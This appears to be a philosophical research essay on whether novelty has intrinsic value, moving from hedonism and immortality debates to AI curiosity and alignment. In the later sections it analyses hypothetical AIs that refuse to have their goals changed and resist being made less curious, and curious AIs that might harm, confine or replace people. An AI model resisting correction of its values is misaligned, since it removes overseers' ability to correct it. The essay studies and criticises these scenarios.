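Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. Suppose somebody's best evening gives 10 points of pleasure, and a machine can replay it exactly without the pleasure fading. A thousand replays would give 10,000 points. If a thousand varied evenings would average 9 points each, they would give only 9,000, so a hedonist has to prefer the replays.

Most people recoil from this, but they may be picturing it wrongly. They tend to imagine being sick of the thousandth replay, but by assumption the person isn't. *Book Review* reports a similar warning from Bostrom, who urges readers not to dismiss lives of artificially produced bliss by reflex. People associate such lives with drugs and pornography, which are poor approximations. A bliss machine could also give a person a different blend of joys on every walk.

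The hedonist has a better argument from pain. Suppose a surgeon operates on a man a hundred times without anaesthetic, erasing his memory after each operation. The hundredth operation seems as bad as the first, even though it contains nothing new. If repetition doesn't make pain less bad, it is hard to see why it should make pleasure less good.

Yudkowsky's defenders can grant all of this. They can accept that the replayed pleasure keeps its worth and still claim that the varied evenings have some further value besides pleasure. If that value is worth 2 points an evening, the varied evenings total 11,000 points, more than the replayed ones. The hedonist will ask why we should believe in this further value, and the defenders have little to offer except the intuition that the debunking argument challenges.

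A comment under the essay *Utopic Nightmares* suggests a different objection to the replays. On some theories of consciousness as computation, two identical copies of a mind have no more moral importance than one. If the same holds for identical experiences, a thousand perfect replays are worth 10 points in total. Variety would then matter a great deal because only different experiences would count separately, even though variety would not be part of anyone's well-being. But this also implies that if the surgeon's last ninety-nine operations were exact repeats, they did no harm, which few people will accept.

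*God Mode Is Boring* argues for interest over bliss by comparing whole societies. In the Pod, a hundred thousand monks remain forever in the highest state of meditative bliss, and nothing happens that anyone could tell a story about. Pala, the island society in Aldous Huxley's last novel, by contrast has art and healthy, educated people. The essay also reinterprets a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who found it repugnant that a vast population of lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller population of very happy ones. It attributes the repugnance mainly to monotony, since Parfit's world consists of trillions of identical, mildly contented lives.

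We can test whether monotony is the main reason Parfit's conclusion seems repugnant by changing only that feature. Suppose the trillions of people lead varied lives, full of small discoveries, but are still only barely glad to be alive. I expect most readers of Parfit will still find the conclusion repugnant. If so, monotony isn't the main reason.

The Pod and Pala differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the value of novelty. Pala also has friendship and art, so someone can prefer it without valuing novelty at all. Readers may also prefer Pala because a world with no stories is dull to read about, even though the monks living in it aren't bored.

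### Williams and the woman who lived too long

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that an endless human life would be intolerably dull. His 1973 essay on the subject begins with a play by Karel Čapek about a woman whose father gave her an elixir when she was 42. It would keep her at that age as long as she kept taking it. At 342 she is bored, indifferent and cold, and she refuses another dose and dies.

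Williams argued that EM's trouble wasn't bad luck. If her character stays the same, everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of that character will already have happened. If her character changes, it isn't clear why the woman of 42 should look forward to the life of the person she would become. He also distinguished two kinds of desire. Conditional desires, such as wanting food and shelter, assume that a person will go on living. Categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, give her a reason to go on living. He thought an immortal person would run out of categorical desires.

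In *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła* (2016), the Polish translation of his 1994 essay *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad*, John Martin Fischer replies that Williams sets an unfair standard by asking for something that could absorb a person at every moment forever. Nobody demands this of an ordinary life, which can be well worth living despite long stretches of boredom and even pain. An endless life could also mix love, work, music and sport, any of which would become boring if someone did nothing else.

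In his main reply, Fischer divides pleasures into self-exhausting and repeatable ones. A man who is afraid of heights may climb Mount Whitney to prove that he can, feel deep satisfaction at the top, and never want to climb anything again. That pleasure is self-exhausting. Repeatable pleasures, such as good food or, in Fischer's own case, Bach's second partita for solo violin, can be completely satisfying, and people still want them again later.

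Whether someone runs out of pleasures depends largely on whether those pleasures are self-exhausting or repeatable. A person who enjoys one pleasure a day would use up 10,000 self-exhausting ones in about twenty-seven years, but would never run out of thirty repeatable ones if each regained its appeal within a month.

Fischer illustrates repeatable pleasure with André, a gourmet he heard about from a colleague. André especially loves goose liver. He remembers it from his childhood in Hungary, from family visits for which relatives saved a week's wages, and from the rare times he found it in Vienna and New York. Once he ordered it at a modest inn in the Swiss Alps and discovered that the cook was a master who had made it for him years before. He stayed three more days and ordered it every night.

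The story is ambiguous evidence about novelty. André's dinners took place in different cities and with different company, and he had a surprising reunion in the Alps, so he may have been enjoying what was new each time. A listener can also keep finding new things in Bach. On the other hand, Fischer admits that repeatable pleasures need spacing, and that three lobster dinners a day would soon disgust anyone. That sounds like satiation, and if many pleasures work like that, a person could live well for a very long time with little novelty.

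Other critics of Williams look for desires that never run out. 1000-Word Philosophy gives the example of a scientist who wants to understand the universe, and also mentions love, friendship and self-improvement. The scientist's desire can last only if there is always more to understand. Friendship seems to depend less on novelty, since people value old friends partly for the years they have already shared.

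The claims in this dispute have since become more careful. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, argue against the Necessary Boredom Thesis and point out that both immortality and boredom come in several kinds. Being tired of a film this month, for example, is very different from having found everything worthwhile in it. A. G. Gorman defends a reading of Williams that avoids the charge of double standards, but concludes that even this reading supports only the weaker claim that, while some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living for ever, no one has good reason to bet on being one of them.

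Even if Williams was right about EM, he didn't show that novelty is good in itself. Her life went badly because she was bored and no longer wanted anything. Novelty would have helped by curing that, as water helps someone who is thirsty. Her case would support the claim that novelty is good in itself only if we imagined her repeating her three hundred years with undiminished pleasure and eager plans, and still judged her life worse for containing nothing new. The replayed evening is a case of the same kind.

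### Bostrom's cup of tea

Bostrom takes up the same worry in what he calls a "post-instrumental" world, where technology has solved every practical problem and nobody's efforts are needed. Fischer's people can at least be useful to each other, but Bostrom's have to find something worth doing when a machine could do it better, and they may have to keep finding it for millions of years.

Bostrom considers whether such long lives, and enormous numbers of people, would use up the ways of being interesting. The Bayesian Investor blog's review, also called *Deep Utopia* (2024), says the book spends many pages on this question and left the reviewer convinced that they were confused. The question is difficult partly because how interesting something is seems to depend on what a person has already encountered. Bostrom jokes that his students probably find his lectures less interesting than they found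 a toy xylophone at the age of one. If interest is measured by how fast people learn, their lives become steadily less interesting from infancy, yet few adults would trade places with a baby. Bostrom suggests that greater sophistication makes up for slower progress.

Some pleasures don't wear out with repetition. *Book Review* quotes a passage in which Bostrom writes that a few decades of study might exhaust what one person can get from Shakespeare, but a nice cup of tea is renewable. The 162,330th cup, on someone's 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one she drank a century before. That number is one more than the 162,329 table legs made by Egan's contented carpenter, whom Yudkowsky used as a warning, and it looks like a joking reference to him. Bostrom seems to be saying that the carpenter's next table leg, or at least his next cup of tea, might be perfectly good.

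Unlike Egan's carver, the tea drinker spends only a small part of her day on tea, and nobody has altered her mind to make her love it. A carpenter who made one table leg every morning and spent the afternoon with friends would be much less disturbing. So the horror of Egan's example may come from how much the carving crowds out and from the software that makes the carver want it, as well as from the repetition.

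Bostrom doesn't expect a world without further progress to be tedious. He compares it to a living kaleidoscope, whose patterns keep changing under fixed rules, so that it stays the same at one level but varies endlessly at others. But a person who understands how the mirrors work may learn no more from the next pattern than Yudkowsky's player learns from recoloured pixels. In that case, the kaleidoscope would provide variety and enjoyment but no novelty.

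According to *Book Review*, Bostrom also suggests that people who run out of art could adjust their standards of what is interesting and learn to notice finer distinctions. Experts sometimes do this, as when a trained listener can hear real differences between two recordings that sound alike to a beginner. But if people alter their standards merely to make the supply last, they are solving the same problem as the carpenter in the same way.

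### Editing boredom out

If changing a person's standards is acceptable, removing boredom might be simpler. *Utopic Nightmares* proposes this for a distant future in which people control both their surroundings and their emotions. Boredom was useful, partly because it drove science forward, but further discoveries may eventually add less to people's happiness than boredom takes away. People could then delete boredom or decide when to feel it. The essay compares this with things people already do, such as avoiding company that makes them angry. One objection is that people need unpredictability to feel excited, but the essay replies that they could change that too.

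By the same reasoning, the essay argues that if there is a best body, a best upbringing and a best set of emotions, everyone should have them, which would make people nearly identical. Most readers will not want to go this far. The author admits having been horrified by this, but adds that an intelligent person from the distant past would be horrified by the present.

Wei Dai had considered editing boredom more selectively. A music lover may regret that his favourite piece no longer moves him, and a wife may wish she were as much in love as she used to be. They might well remove those particular boredoms if they could. But someone who removed some boredoms and left others might end up endlessly repeating the one thing that never bores him. Wei Dai guessed that people who thought it through would reduce some of their boredoms and keep the rest. Anyone who accepts his examples already thinks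 boredom is sometimes a defect.

A critic of *Utopic Nightmares* tried to explain what would be wrong with removing it altogether. The critic imagines an agent that counts V, the number of future states it could still reach, and tries to make V as large as possible. A dead agent has a V of zero. After each action the agent feels a reward R, where

R = (change in V) + c.

When the agent can't increase V any further, the first term is zero and it feels c forever, which is endless bliss if c is positive and painful if c is negative. The critic thinks evolution gave humans a negative c. This may have been useful, much as some computer search methods deliberately accept a worse result now and then to avoid getting stuck at a point that is better than everything near it but worse than something further away. Editing boredom out means raising c, which makes the agent feel better but doesn't change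 V. The critic objects that people would be giving up well-being to feel better.

That last step doesn't follow from the model. If V is already as high as it can go, raising c does the agent no harm, so it has no reason not to be happy. Raising c does harm only if a higher V is possible and discomfort would have driven the agent to find it. In that case, boredom is valuable as a means of exploring, just as the debunker claims. V also measures how many possibilities are open to the agent, which has little to do with how many new things it experiences, since an agent could have the maximum V without ever pursuing any of those possibilities.

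In the discussion that followed *Utopic Nightmares*, its author argued that people with complete control of their world would know whether anything better was left to find. An opponent replied that they could find out only by exploring far enough from what they already had, and that the dinosaurs had also been well adapted until conditions changed. Both arguments concern how long exploring remains useful.

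Another commenter on *Utopic Nightmares* listed creativity as a terminal value and regarded endless life in a steady state as morally equivalent to death. The author asked whether, if people had discovered every exciting truth, the commenter would accept feeling exactly the same thrill of discovery directly. The commenter would rather die, and compared the offer to a drug that brings endless happiness but cuts the user off from reality.

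This answer is intuitively very clear because the offer keeps the enjoyment and removes only the discovery. But the drug example also involves false beliefs and isolation, which many people object to whether or not they care about novelty, as they would object to a friend who was really an actor. In a case without deception, a retired mathematician knows every theorem she could ever understand, knows that she does, and feels fresh delight each time she goes through an old proof. It is much harder to say what she lacks.

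The same reader doubted that anyone would ever be in her position, because mathematics has no end. Finding another digit of pi is routine, since one recipe produces them all. No such recipe exists for the busy beaver numbers, which measure how long computer programs of a given size can run before they stop, so finding more of them would keep requiring new ideas. This is a reason to expect that novelty will remain available, at least to minds able to follow the mathematics. A related comment on boredom applies to everyone else. We can prevent boredom by providing interesting things to do, just as we can prevent pain by preventing injuries, without removing the ability to feel either.

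Whether an edited person has lost anything may depend on whether we ask her before or after the change. Before it, she might reject the change because she values new things. Afterwards, she is glad of it. In answering the second half of Williams's dilemma, Fischer points out that people already expect their values to change. Someone who loves the excitement of Manhattan may foresee a time when she will prefer warmth and quiet, without regarding that future as a kind of death. Fischer thinks what matters is whether the change comes from reflecting on her experience or from something like brainwashing. By that standard, a woman might have nothing to regret if she gradually stopped wanting novelty, but she might have a complaint if the desire was removed before she could think about it.

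### How many people would choose an interesting life?

The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate describe a "psychologically rich" life as one full of varied, interesting experiences that change how a person sees the world. With colleagues, they asked people in nine countries to choose between a happy life, a meaningful life and a psychologically rich one. Between about 7 and 17 per cent chose the psychologically rich life, depending on the country, while the happy life was the most popular everywhere. In a separate survey, more than a quarter of Americans and about a third of Koreans said that undoing the event they regretted most would have made their lives psychologically richer.

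A forced choice records only what people put first, not how many of them value novelty at all. Someone who ranks the rich life third may still want a lot of variety. But the low figures do fit Hanson's suspicion that an essayist who puts novelty near the top of his list is unusual.

The people who chose the rich life are more informative because they turned down a happier one. If they took the question literally, enjoyment can't fully explain their choice. But they may have doubted that an interesting life would be less happy, or been thinking of the stories they would have to tell. Oishi and Westgate also count changes of perspective as part of richness, which makes it closer to growing understanding than to a supply of new experiences. A better question would describe two lives with equal happiness, friendship and understanding, but more new experiences in one of them.

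Even if everyone surveyed gave the same answer, that wouldn't prove that novelty is good regardless of what anyone wants, since they all inherited the same taste for exploring. The surveys matter more to those who think a person's good depends on what she would want after reflection. They would expect the value of novelty to vary from person to person. An adventurous life could be better for a woman who would choose it knowing what it involves, but no better for her sister, who wouldn't.

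## Would a mind that explores only as a means come to value novelty?

If an adventurous life is better only for someone who would choose it, a mind with no taste for adventure loses nothing by living without it. But many people expect every intelligent mind to have that taste. They reason that a machine that never tried anything new would learn too little to be good at anything. They conclude that a very capable machine would have to love novelty, and might fill the future with things people would love too.

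In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that a superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, would come to value novelty. They argue that it could get the benefits of curiosity by estimating the value of information, so it would have no reason to give itself a desire for novelty and might well replace an existing one with something more efficient.

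### Why add a desire?

As with the buried treasure, an agent can allow for discoveries that nobody predicted by tracking how often investigating odd things has led to something useful. Yudkowsky and Soares add that human curiosity already contains rough predictions of this kind. People are very curious about a strange squawk from the bathroom, but not about finding their hand still attached to their wrist in the morning. Evolution took millions of years to tune these reactions, while a machine could revise its own much faster.

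The human reactions are also out of date. For a long time, people were satisfied with the explanation that Thor's anger caused lightning. The mathematics of how lightning really works often bores students, although it is far more useful than the story. A machine that estimated usefulness would study the mathematics and would not spend an afternoon on a puzzle game.

Suppose a machine wants only to make titanium cubes, and someone offers to add a desire for novelty. It has enough titanium for 100 cubes. With the new desire, it would use a tenth of the titanium for experiments that don't help it make cubes, and it would value those experiments at 30 points.

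| What the machine does | Score if only cubes count | Score if cubes and novelty both count |
|---|---|---|
| Makes 100 cubes | 100 | 100 |
| Makes 90 cubes and runs the experiments | 90 | 120 |

The machine can foresee that after the change it would value novelty as well as cubes, and would be glad it had changed. But it makes the decision now, when it values only cubes, so it declines. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with offering a person a pill that would make her obsessed with titanium cubes. The fact that she would beg to stay that way after taking the pill gives her no reason to take it.

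Promising the machine pleasure doesn't help either. If it doesn't care about feeling good, the promise gives it no reason to accept. If it does care, it could arrange to feel good all the time instead of only when it discovers something. People open car doors to get into cars, and few would want a drug that made them feel delighted whenever they opened one. Someone who took it might keep opening and closing the door instead of going anywhere.

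The cube-maker should answer differently if curiosity would make it better at making cubes. If it calculates so badly that curiosity would raise its output per unit of titanium by more than a ninth, it would end up with more cubes even after using a tenth of its titanium on useless experiments. Some of Sorg and colleagues' simulated birds were in a similar position, because a reward for trying neglected actions helped only the birds that couldn't plan far enough ahead.

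Even then, the machine would need only a rule of thumb. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a chess player can protect her pawns without being fond of them. Traditional chess programs give each pawn a fixed value because they can't calculate every line to the end of the game. But when such a program finds a forced checkmate, it gives up as many pawns as the checkmate requires. A cube-maker could likewise add a bonus to unfamiliar experiments and ignore the bonus whenever it could calculate their value directly.

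### The cheesecake eater

Yudkowsky and Soares treat boredom in the same way. Their example is a mind that spends its first million years and one galaxy's resources trying cheesecakes, then eats only the best one for ever. They chose cheesecake because nobody can work out the tastiest recipe in advance, so the mind has to taste candidates. A titanium cube, by contrast, has an exact description. The mind ignores sugar cubes, which clearly aren't cheesecake, and never repeats a recipe while searching.

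During its first million years, the mind was more willing to try new foods than any other eater in history. Its later repetition doesn't mean that something has gone wrong. The mind knows that a human would be bored in its place, but it isn't trying to live a life that would interest a human.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind incapable of boredom would not overlook a better technology, because it would have tried every technology with the slightest chance of helping while it was using up the first galaxy. This holds only if the world then stays the same, since a changing world would send the cheesecake eater back to exploring from time to time.

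They expect a real superintelligence to have very complicated goals that are only loosely related to what its makers trained it to do, rather than to care only about cheesecake. Some goals would lead a mind to produce a lot of novelty without wanting any for itself. For example, a mind that cared about people who like new things would have a reason to keep giving them new things. Whether the future contains novelty therefore depends on everything the machines care about, not just on whether they get bored.

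### Learning to calculate

A commenter on Soares's *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* objects to this argument on the grounds that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour, but first has to become that intelligent. The commenter thinks a built-in drive for curiosity is a very effective way to get there, because an agent with one can improve its skills through free play, and concludes that engineers will end up with curious machines unless they make a considerable effort to avoid it.

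Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, takes a similar view. In *Intro to brain-like-AI safety*, he lists an innate drive for curiosity as "plausibly essential for general intelligence". Oudeyer's robots provide some support for this, because the one that pursued its own learning progress found a way to move the ball that it would have been unlikely to find by focusing on the ball alone.

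The longest comment under Soares's post argues that machines have other ways to learn. In one of the crudest, an agent usually takes the action it thinks best and occasionally acts at random. Even this works surprisingly well when many copies of the agent pool their experience, because no copy has to learn enough in its own lifetime to make up for the time it spent exploring.

A large group can even explore without any of its members exploring. Suppose a company has a thousand delivery robots and thinks there is a 5% chance that a new route is faster than the usual one. It could program fifty robots to be certain that the new route is faster and the rest to be certain that it isn't. Each robot takes the route it believes is best, and by evening the company has fifty trials of the new route. The commenter calls such robots "zealous closed-minded fanatics" and points out that they look like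 the opposite of curious. As results come in, the company can change how many robots it assigns to each belief. Statisticians call this method posterior sampling.

Machines can also learn from what people have already done. The commenter mentions the enormous amount of video showing people trying things, including idiotic stunts, and suggests that humans may have explored so much that a machine hardly needs to. This explains well how a language model can learn a great deal without a curiosity drive. But the people who made those records were often curious, so the machine still depends on their curiosity. Once it has learned everything in the records, it needs its own way to choose what to investigate.

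Random actions are also much less useful when success requires a long series of correct ones. If a task takes twenty steps and the agent has four choices at each, a random series has about one chance in a trillion of being right, so even a million copies would need about a million attempts each. Rewarding progress would help a lot. This supports the commenter who thinks engineers will want built-in curiosity, but it doesn't show that the agent must keep it after learning to plan.

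### Boredom during childhood

In the comments on Jessica Taylor's *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, an essay on why it is hard to give AI systems human values, two people discussed how long a machine would need such a drive. Taylor had criticized Yudkowsky for using boredom as an example of a human value, because she thought it was a means to other values. She preferred avoiding pain as an example. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia feel pain but aren't troubled by it, which suggests that the desire to avoid pain is separate from the feeling of pain and that a mind can lack it.

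A commenter asked Taylor what she meant by "instrumental", since every desire is instrumental from the point of view of evolution. The commenter thought that within a person's life, boredom is unpleasant in itself, regardless of what else the person wants. Taylor replied that boredom is still useful within a lifetime, because it makes people look for activities that may earn them money, impress others or bring them friends. She thought curiosity was partly innate and partly learned.

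The commenter compared boredom with the fear of heights. That fear is useful because falling off a cliff stops people from accomplishing anything else, but individuals don't have the fear for that reason. They would be born with it even if they grew up somewhere heights were harmless. Taylor answered that some fears need to be taught. She had heard that children don't start out afraid of snakes but easily learn to be when they see other people's fear, and that they don't learn to fear flowers in the same way. She added that mountain climbers must mostly work out which heights are dangerous by reasoning.

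The two were partly addressing different questions, since the commenter was explaining where boredom comes from and Taylor was explaining what it does for people. Babies' early interest in new things supports the commenter's view that boredom is largely innate. But an innate feeling can also be useful throughout life, so both could be right.

They also disagreed about machines. Taylor wasn't worried about a takeover by an AI that was much like a human but never got bored, because she thought it would be bad at open-ended tasks. The commenter thought a designer who cared only about performance would give an AI boredom during its "childhood" and make it fade to nothing as the AI learned better strategies. Taylor agreed that curiosity is more helpful early in life and that an AI could later learn to explore as a means. She wasn't sure, but she didn't think replacing innate curiosity with learned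 strategies was obviously bad by the standards of human values.

A simple example shows why the timing matters. Suppose a machine will work for 100 years and would produce 1 point a year if it never got bored. Boredom would make it spend a tenth of its time on useless novelties, but would also lead it to discoveries in the first ten years that made it 5% more productive for the other ninety.

| Boredom | Points in the first 10 years | Points in the other 90 years | Total |
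|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Throughout its life | 9 | 85 | 94 |
| Only in the first ten years | 9 | 94.5 | 103.5 |

With these numbers, temporary boredom is best and permanent boredom is worse than none, so someone who cared only about the machine's output would want its boredom to fade. The machine might object at the age of ten if by then it had come to value new things for their own sake. It might see the fading as the loss of something important, as Yudkowsky probably would if someone offered to remove his boredom. The designer's plan works most smoothly if boredom guides what the machine learns but the machine never comes to want to keep it.

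### How language models explore

Language models first learn by predicting text that people have written, and developers then often train them with rewards. Researchers have recently begun testing them on bandit problems. Thomas Schmied and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 2 models in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025). They had a model reason in writing about which of ten options to try, using a rule that adds a bonus to options it has rarely tried, much like Lai and Robbins's optimistic estimates. The written reasoning was correct 87% of the time. But even when it was correct, the model chose the option the rule recommended only 21% of the time, and in 58% of cases it chose the option that had given the best rewards so far.

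The model could often calculate what was worth exploring, but the calculation had little influence on what it did. This complicates the view that calculation can simply replace curiosity. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who describe a machine whose calculations do determine its actions, but it does show that a real system may be able to make such calculations without being able to act on them.

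Schmied and colleagues then trained models on bandit problems with ordinary rewards, which made the models explore more. When they also gave a model an extra point each time it tried a new option, the share of options it tried rose from about 50% to 70%, and it came closer to the best possible results. This is the fixed bonus for novelty again, but here the researchers used it during training to change the model's habits.

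Other models have explored well without such a bonus. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), Lan Pan, Hanbo Xie and Robert Wilson compared people and language models on Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to create new ones. People discovered 42 elements on average. Most of the models found fewer, but o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, found 177. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current ones explore.

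Exploratory behaviour does not show that a system values novelty. The aim of Little Alchemy 2 is to discover new elements, so a model can do well by pursuing that aim. A system that explored purely as a means might also do things that look idle. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that pokes at its surroundings at random, looks into small anomalies and sets aside time for topics that seem unimportant, because this has proved useful in the long run.

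Asking a language model whether it values novelty for its own sake doesn't settle the question. The model is trained on many people's descriptions of their love of discovery, so it can produce a convincing description of its own whether or not it has anything similar. Soares argues that, for emotions in general, being good at predicting how people talk about a feeling is different from having it, and that even if an AI had something like the feeling, it might not influence the AI's choices the way it influences ours.

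Experimenters could learn more by giving a model the same kind of test as the visitor on her last evening in town, a choice between familiar and unfamiliar options when it will have no later chance to use what it learns. But if training had rewarded the model for trying new options, it might choose the unfamiliar one from habit. To find out whether it wanted novelty for its own sake, the experimenters would also need to test whether it planned for novelty in very different situations and tried to protect that preference when someone proposed removing it.

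### Would it keep the desire?

Training could turn exploring into an end for a machine, as evolution may have done for people. Yudkowsky and Soares write that language models might end up with instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values, as humans did. They add that if a machine's early training rewarded it for exploring at random, it might develop its own instincts and desires about what is worth finding out.

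One of their own examples makes this seem less far-fetched than the cheesecake eater does. They imagine an AI with 200 strange goals, one of which is that computer code should use memory elegantly. This instinct was once useful for some other purpose, and training left it in place after that purpose was gone. If that can happen with elegant code, it can happen with novelty, which is useful for learning almost anything.

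They nevertheless think that an AI with a basic drive for curiosity might well replace it with a more efficient calculation, because a machine can usually get more of whatever it wants by using its resources efficiently. This is a good argument about a machine that sees its curiosity only as a tool. A cube-maker that noticed it was wasting titanium on pointless experiments would have good reason to stop.

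But that argument doesn't apply to a machine that wants novelty as an end. In the example with the cubes, such a machine scores 120 by its current values if it keeps its desire for novelty and 100 if it removes that desire. So it should refuse to become a pure cube-maker for the same reason that a pure cube-maker should refuse to become curious. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in a footnote, where they expect pressure towards more efficient exploring only in AIs that don't prefer to explore in an emotional way.

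The machine could still make some of its exploring more efficient. Someone who loves reading for its own sake can use an index to find a fact she needs for work, then spend the evening with a novel. Similarly, the machine could calculate which experiments would help it make cubes and separately run others because they interested it.

Many machines may fall between these two. Training may leave a machine with a tendency to explore and no settled view about whether exploring matters in itself. Such a machine might drop the tendency when it noticed the waste, or come to regard it as part of what it cares about. Reflection alone doesn't favour either result, since people who think about their own curiosity usually decide to keep it. But a machine could have the drive to explore without approving of it. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* mentions that people have additional mental machinery that makes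 them enjoy being curious, approve of it in themselves and even feel some kinship with a raccoon fiddling with a container in the trash.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident of a narrower claim, that AIs won't care about curiosity in its human form. This seems better supported, because there are many ways to reward exploring. The artificial agents in Gruaz and colleagues' simulations behaved quite differently depending on whether their built-in reward was for surprise, rarity or information. A machine that came to value surprise as an end might watch static forever, which would count as wanting something like novelty for its own sake but would reassure few people.

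### A maximally curious machine

Elon Musk has suggested that curiosity could protect people from AI. When he founded xAI in 2023, he proposed making its AI "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking". He thought that an AI trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", just as Earth is far more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

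Scott Alexander objected in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity is rarely good for the flies. An AI might find suffering people more interesting than happy ones. It might help half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. Or it might dissect a few thousand people, learn the general principles, and study simulations from then on.

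Musk's comparison with Mars is also the wrong one, because a maximally curious AI would compare people with everything else it could do with the same matter and energy. Suppose it could learn 100 units a year by observing humanity, 1 unit by observing Mars and 1,000 by running simulations on the resources that humanity uses. It would replace people with the simulations, even though people were a hundred times as interesting as Mars. In a footnote to *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares also objects that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a drive for curiosity.

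People would also become less interesting as the AI learned about them. If the amount it could learn from them each year halved every century, they would be less interesting than Mars after seven centuries, assuming Mars stayed as it was. Alexander gives the example of scientists who set up colonies of contented rats, saw what happened and went back to other experiments. He suspects that after a thousand years of studying happy humans, an AI would find the idea of intelligent lizard-people more appealing.

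Musk's defenders could answer that people, unlike a puzzle with one solution, keep inventing things and changing one another's lives, so there may always be more to learn from them. A curious AI should also hesitate to destroy something it can't recreate, in case it later has new questions about it. These are the best arguments for the proposal, and they might give such an AI a reason to preserve some people, or at least detailed records of them. But they give it no reason to let those people live as they wish, because it could keep them captive and study them for generations, as zoos do with animals.

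The proposal also assumes that engineers could give an AI the right kind of curiosity. Alexander imagines training one by rewarding whatever looks curious, until it uncovers lost Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. But the AI might have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, a goal that an empty solar system would satisfy. If it were curious only about things that already exist, it might forbid people to have children because they would make the world more complicated. If it were attracted to mathematical complexity, it might prefer random noise to people, like the surprise-seeking machines that get stuck in front of a television.

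The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* explains why a simple formula won't solve this. People are much more curious about what Arthur told Bob about Charlie than about how many of carbon's electrons can form bonds, although the chemistry matters far more. A child who loves dinosaurs may have no interest in his history homework. To give an AI human curiosity, its makers would have to reconcile these conflicting interests, turn the result into something they could train for, and make sure the AI had really adopted it. The post points out that they would face the same difficulties in giving it human values directly.

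Successfully giving an AI a human sense of what is interesting wouldn't guarantee a good result either, since people are often more curious about conflict than about harmony. Such an AI might leave poverty and disease in place to see how people cope.

Yudkowsky and Soares think events have already shown how hard it is to control what an AI cares about. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* (If Anyone Builds It), they describe how xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk complained that Grok was too eager to please and said the problem was in the underlying model rather than its instructions. The episode is good evidence that a few sentences of instruction can have unintended effects, but it is weak evidence about curiosity, because the instruction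 concerned politics and nobody had tested Grok for curiosity.

Alexander admits that any AI company, not only xAI, would find it difficult to give an AI a particular goal. He thinks an AI that wants to understand the universe would be admirable, as long as its makers don't rely on that goal alone to keep people safe. He would rather they first learned to build an AI that follows orders. Musk could then order it to be maximally curious, and if it started dissecting people, he could tell it to stop. An AI whose only goal was curiosity would obey him only when obeying helped it learn, and it would resist being made less curious for the same reason that the cube-maker refuses the pill.
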